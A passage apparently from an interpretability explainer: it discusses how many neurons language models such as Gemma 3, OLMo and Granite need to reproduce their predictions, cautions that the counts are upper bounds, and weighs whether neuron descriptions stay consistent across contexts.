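| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has far more neurons. The post is a first report from a little-known group. Its numbers are upper bounds, since keeping the strongest activations doesn't necessarily give the smallest sufficient set. They also concern ordinary text, where a single prediction can draw on grammar, facts and style, so they don't show how many neurons one narrow behaviour needs.

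The one-job claim is compatible with these counts. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so even ten-word descriptions of each would total 13 million words.

Sharing neurons between behaviours shortens such a list only if each neuron's description stays the same from one behaviour to the next. The evidence on this is mixed. The heuristic labels of Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons often differed depending on whether the arithmetic was written in symbols, words or code. In the string-closing circuit, only some nodes had exactly the same meaning throughout the training text. Descriptions based on output may transfer better, because Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move the neuron to most other layers.
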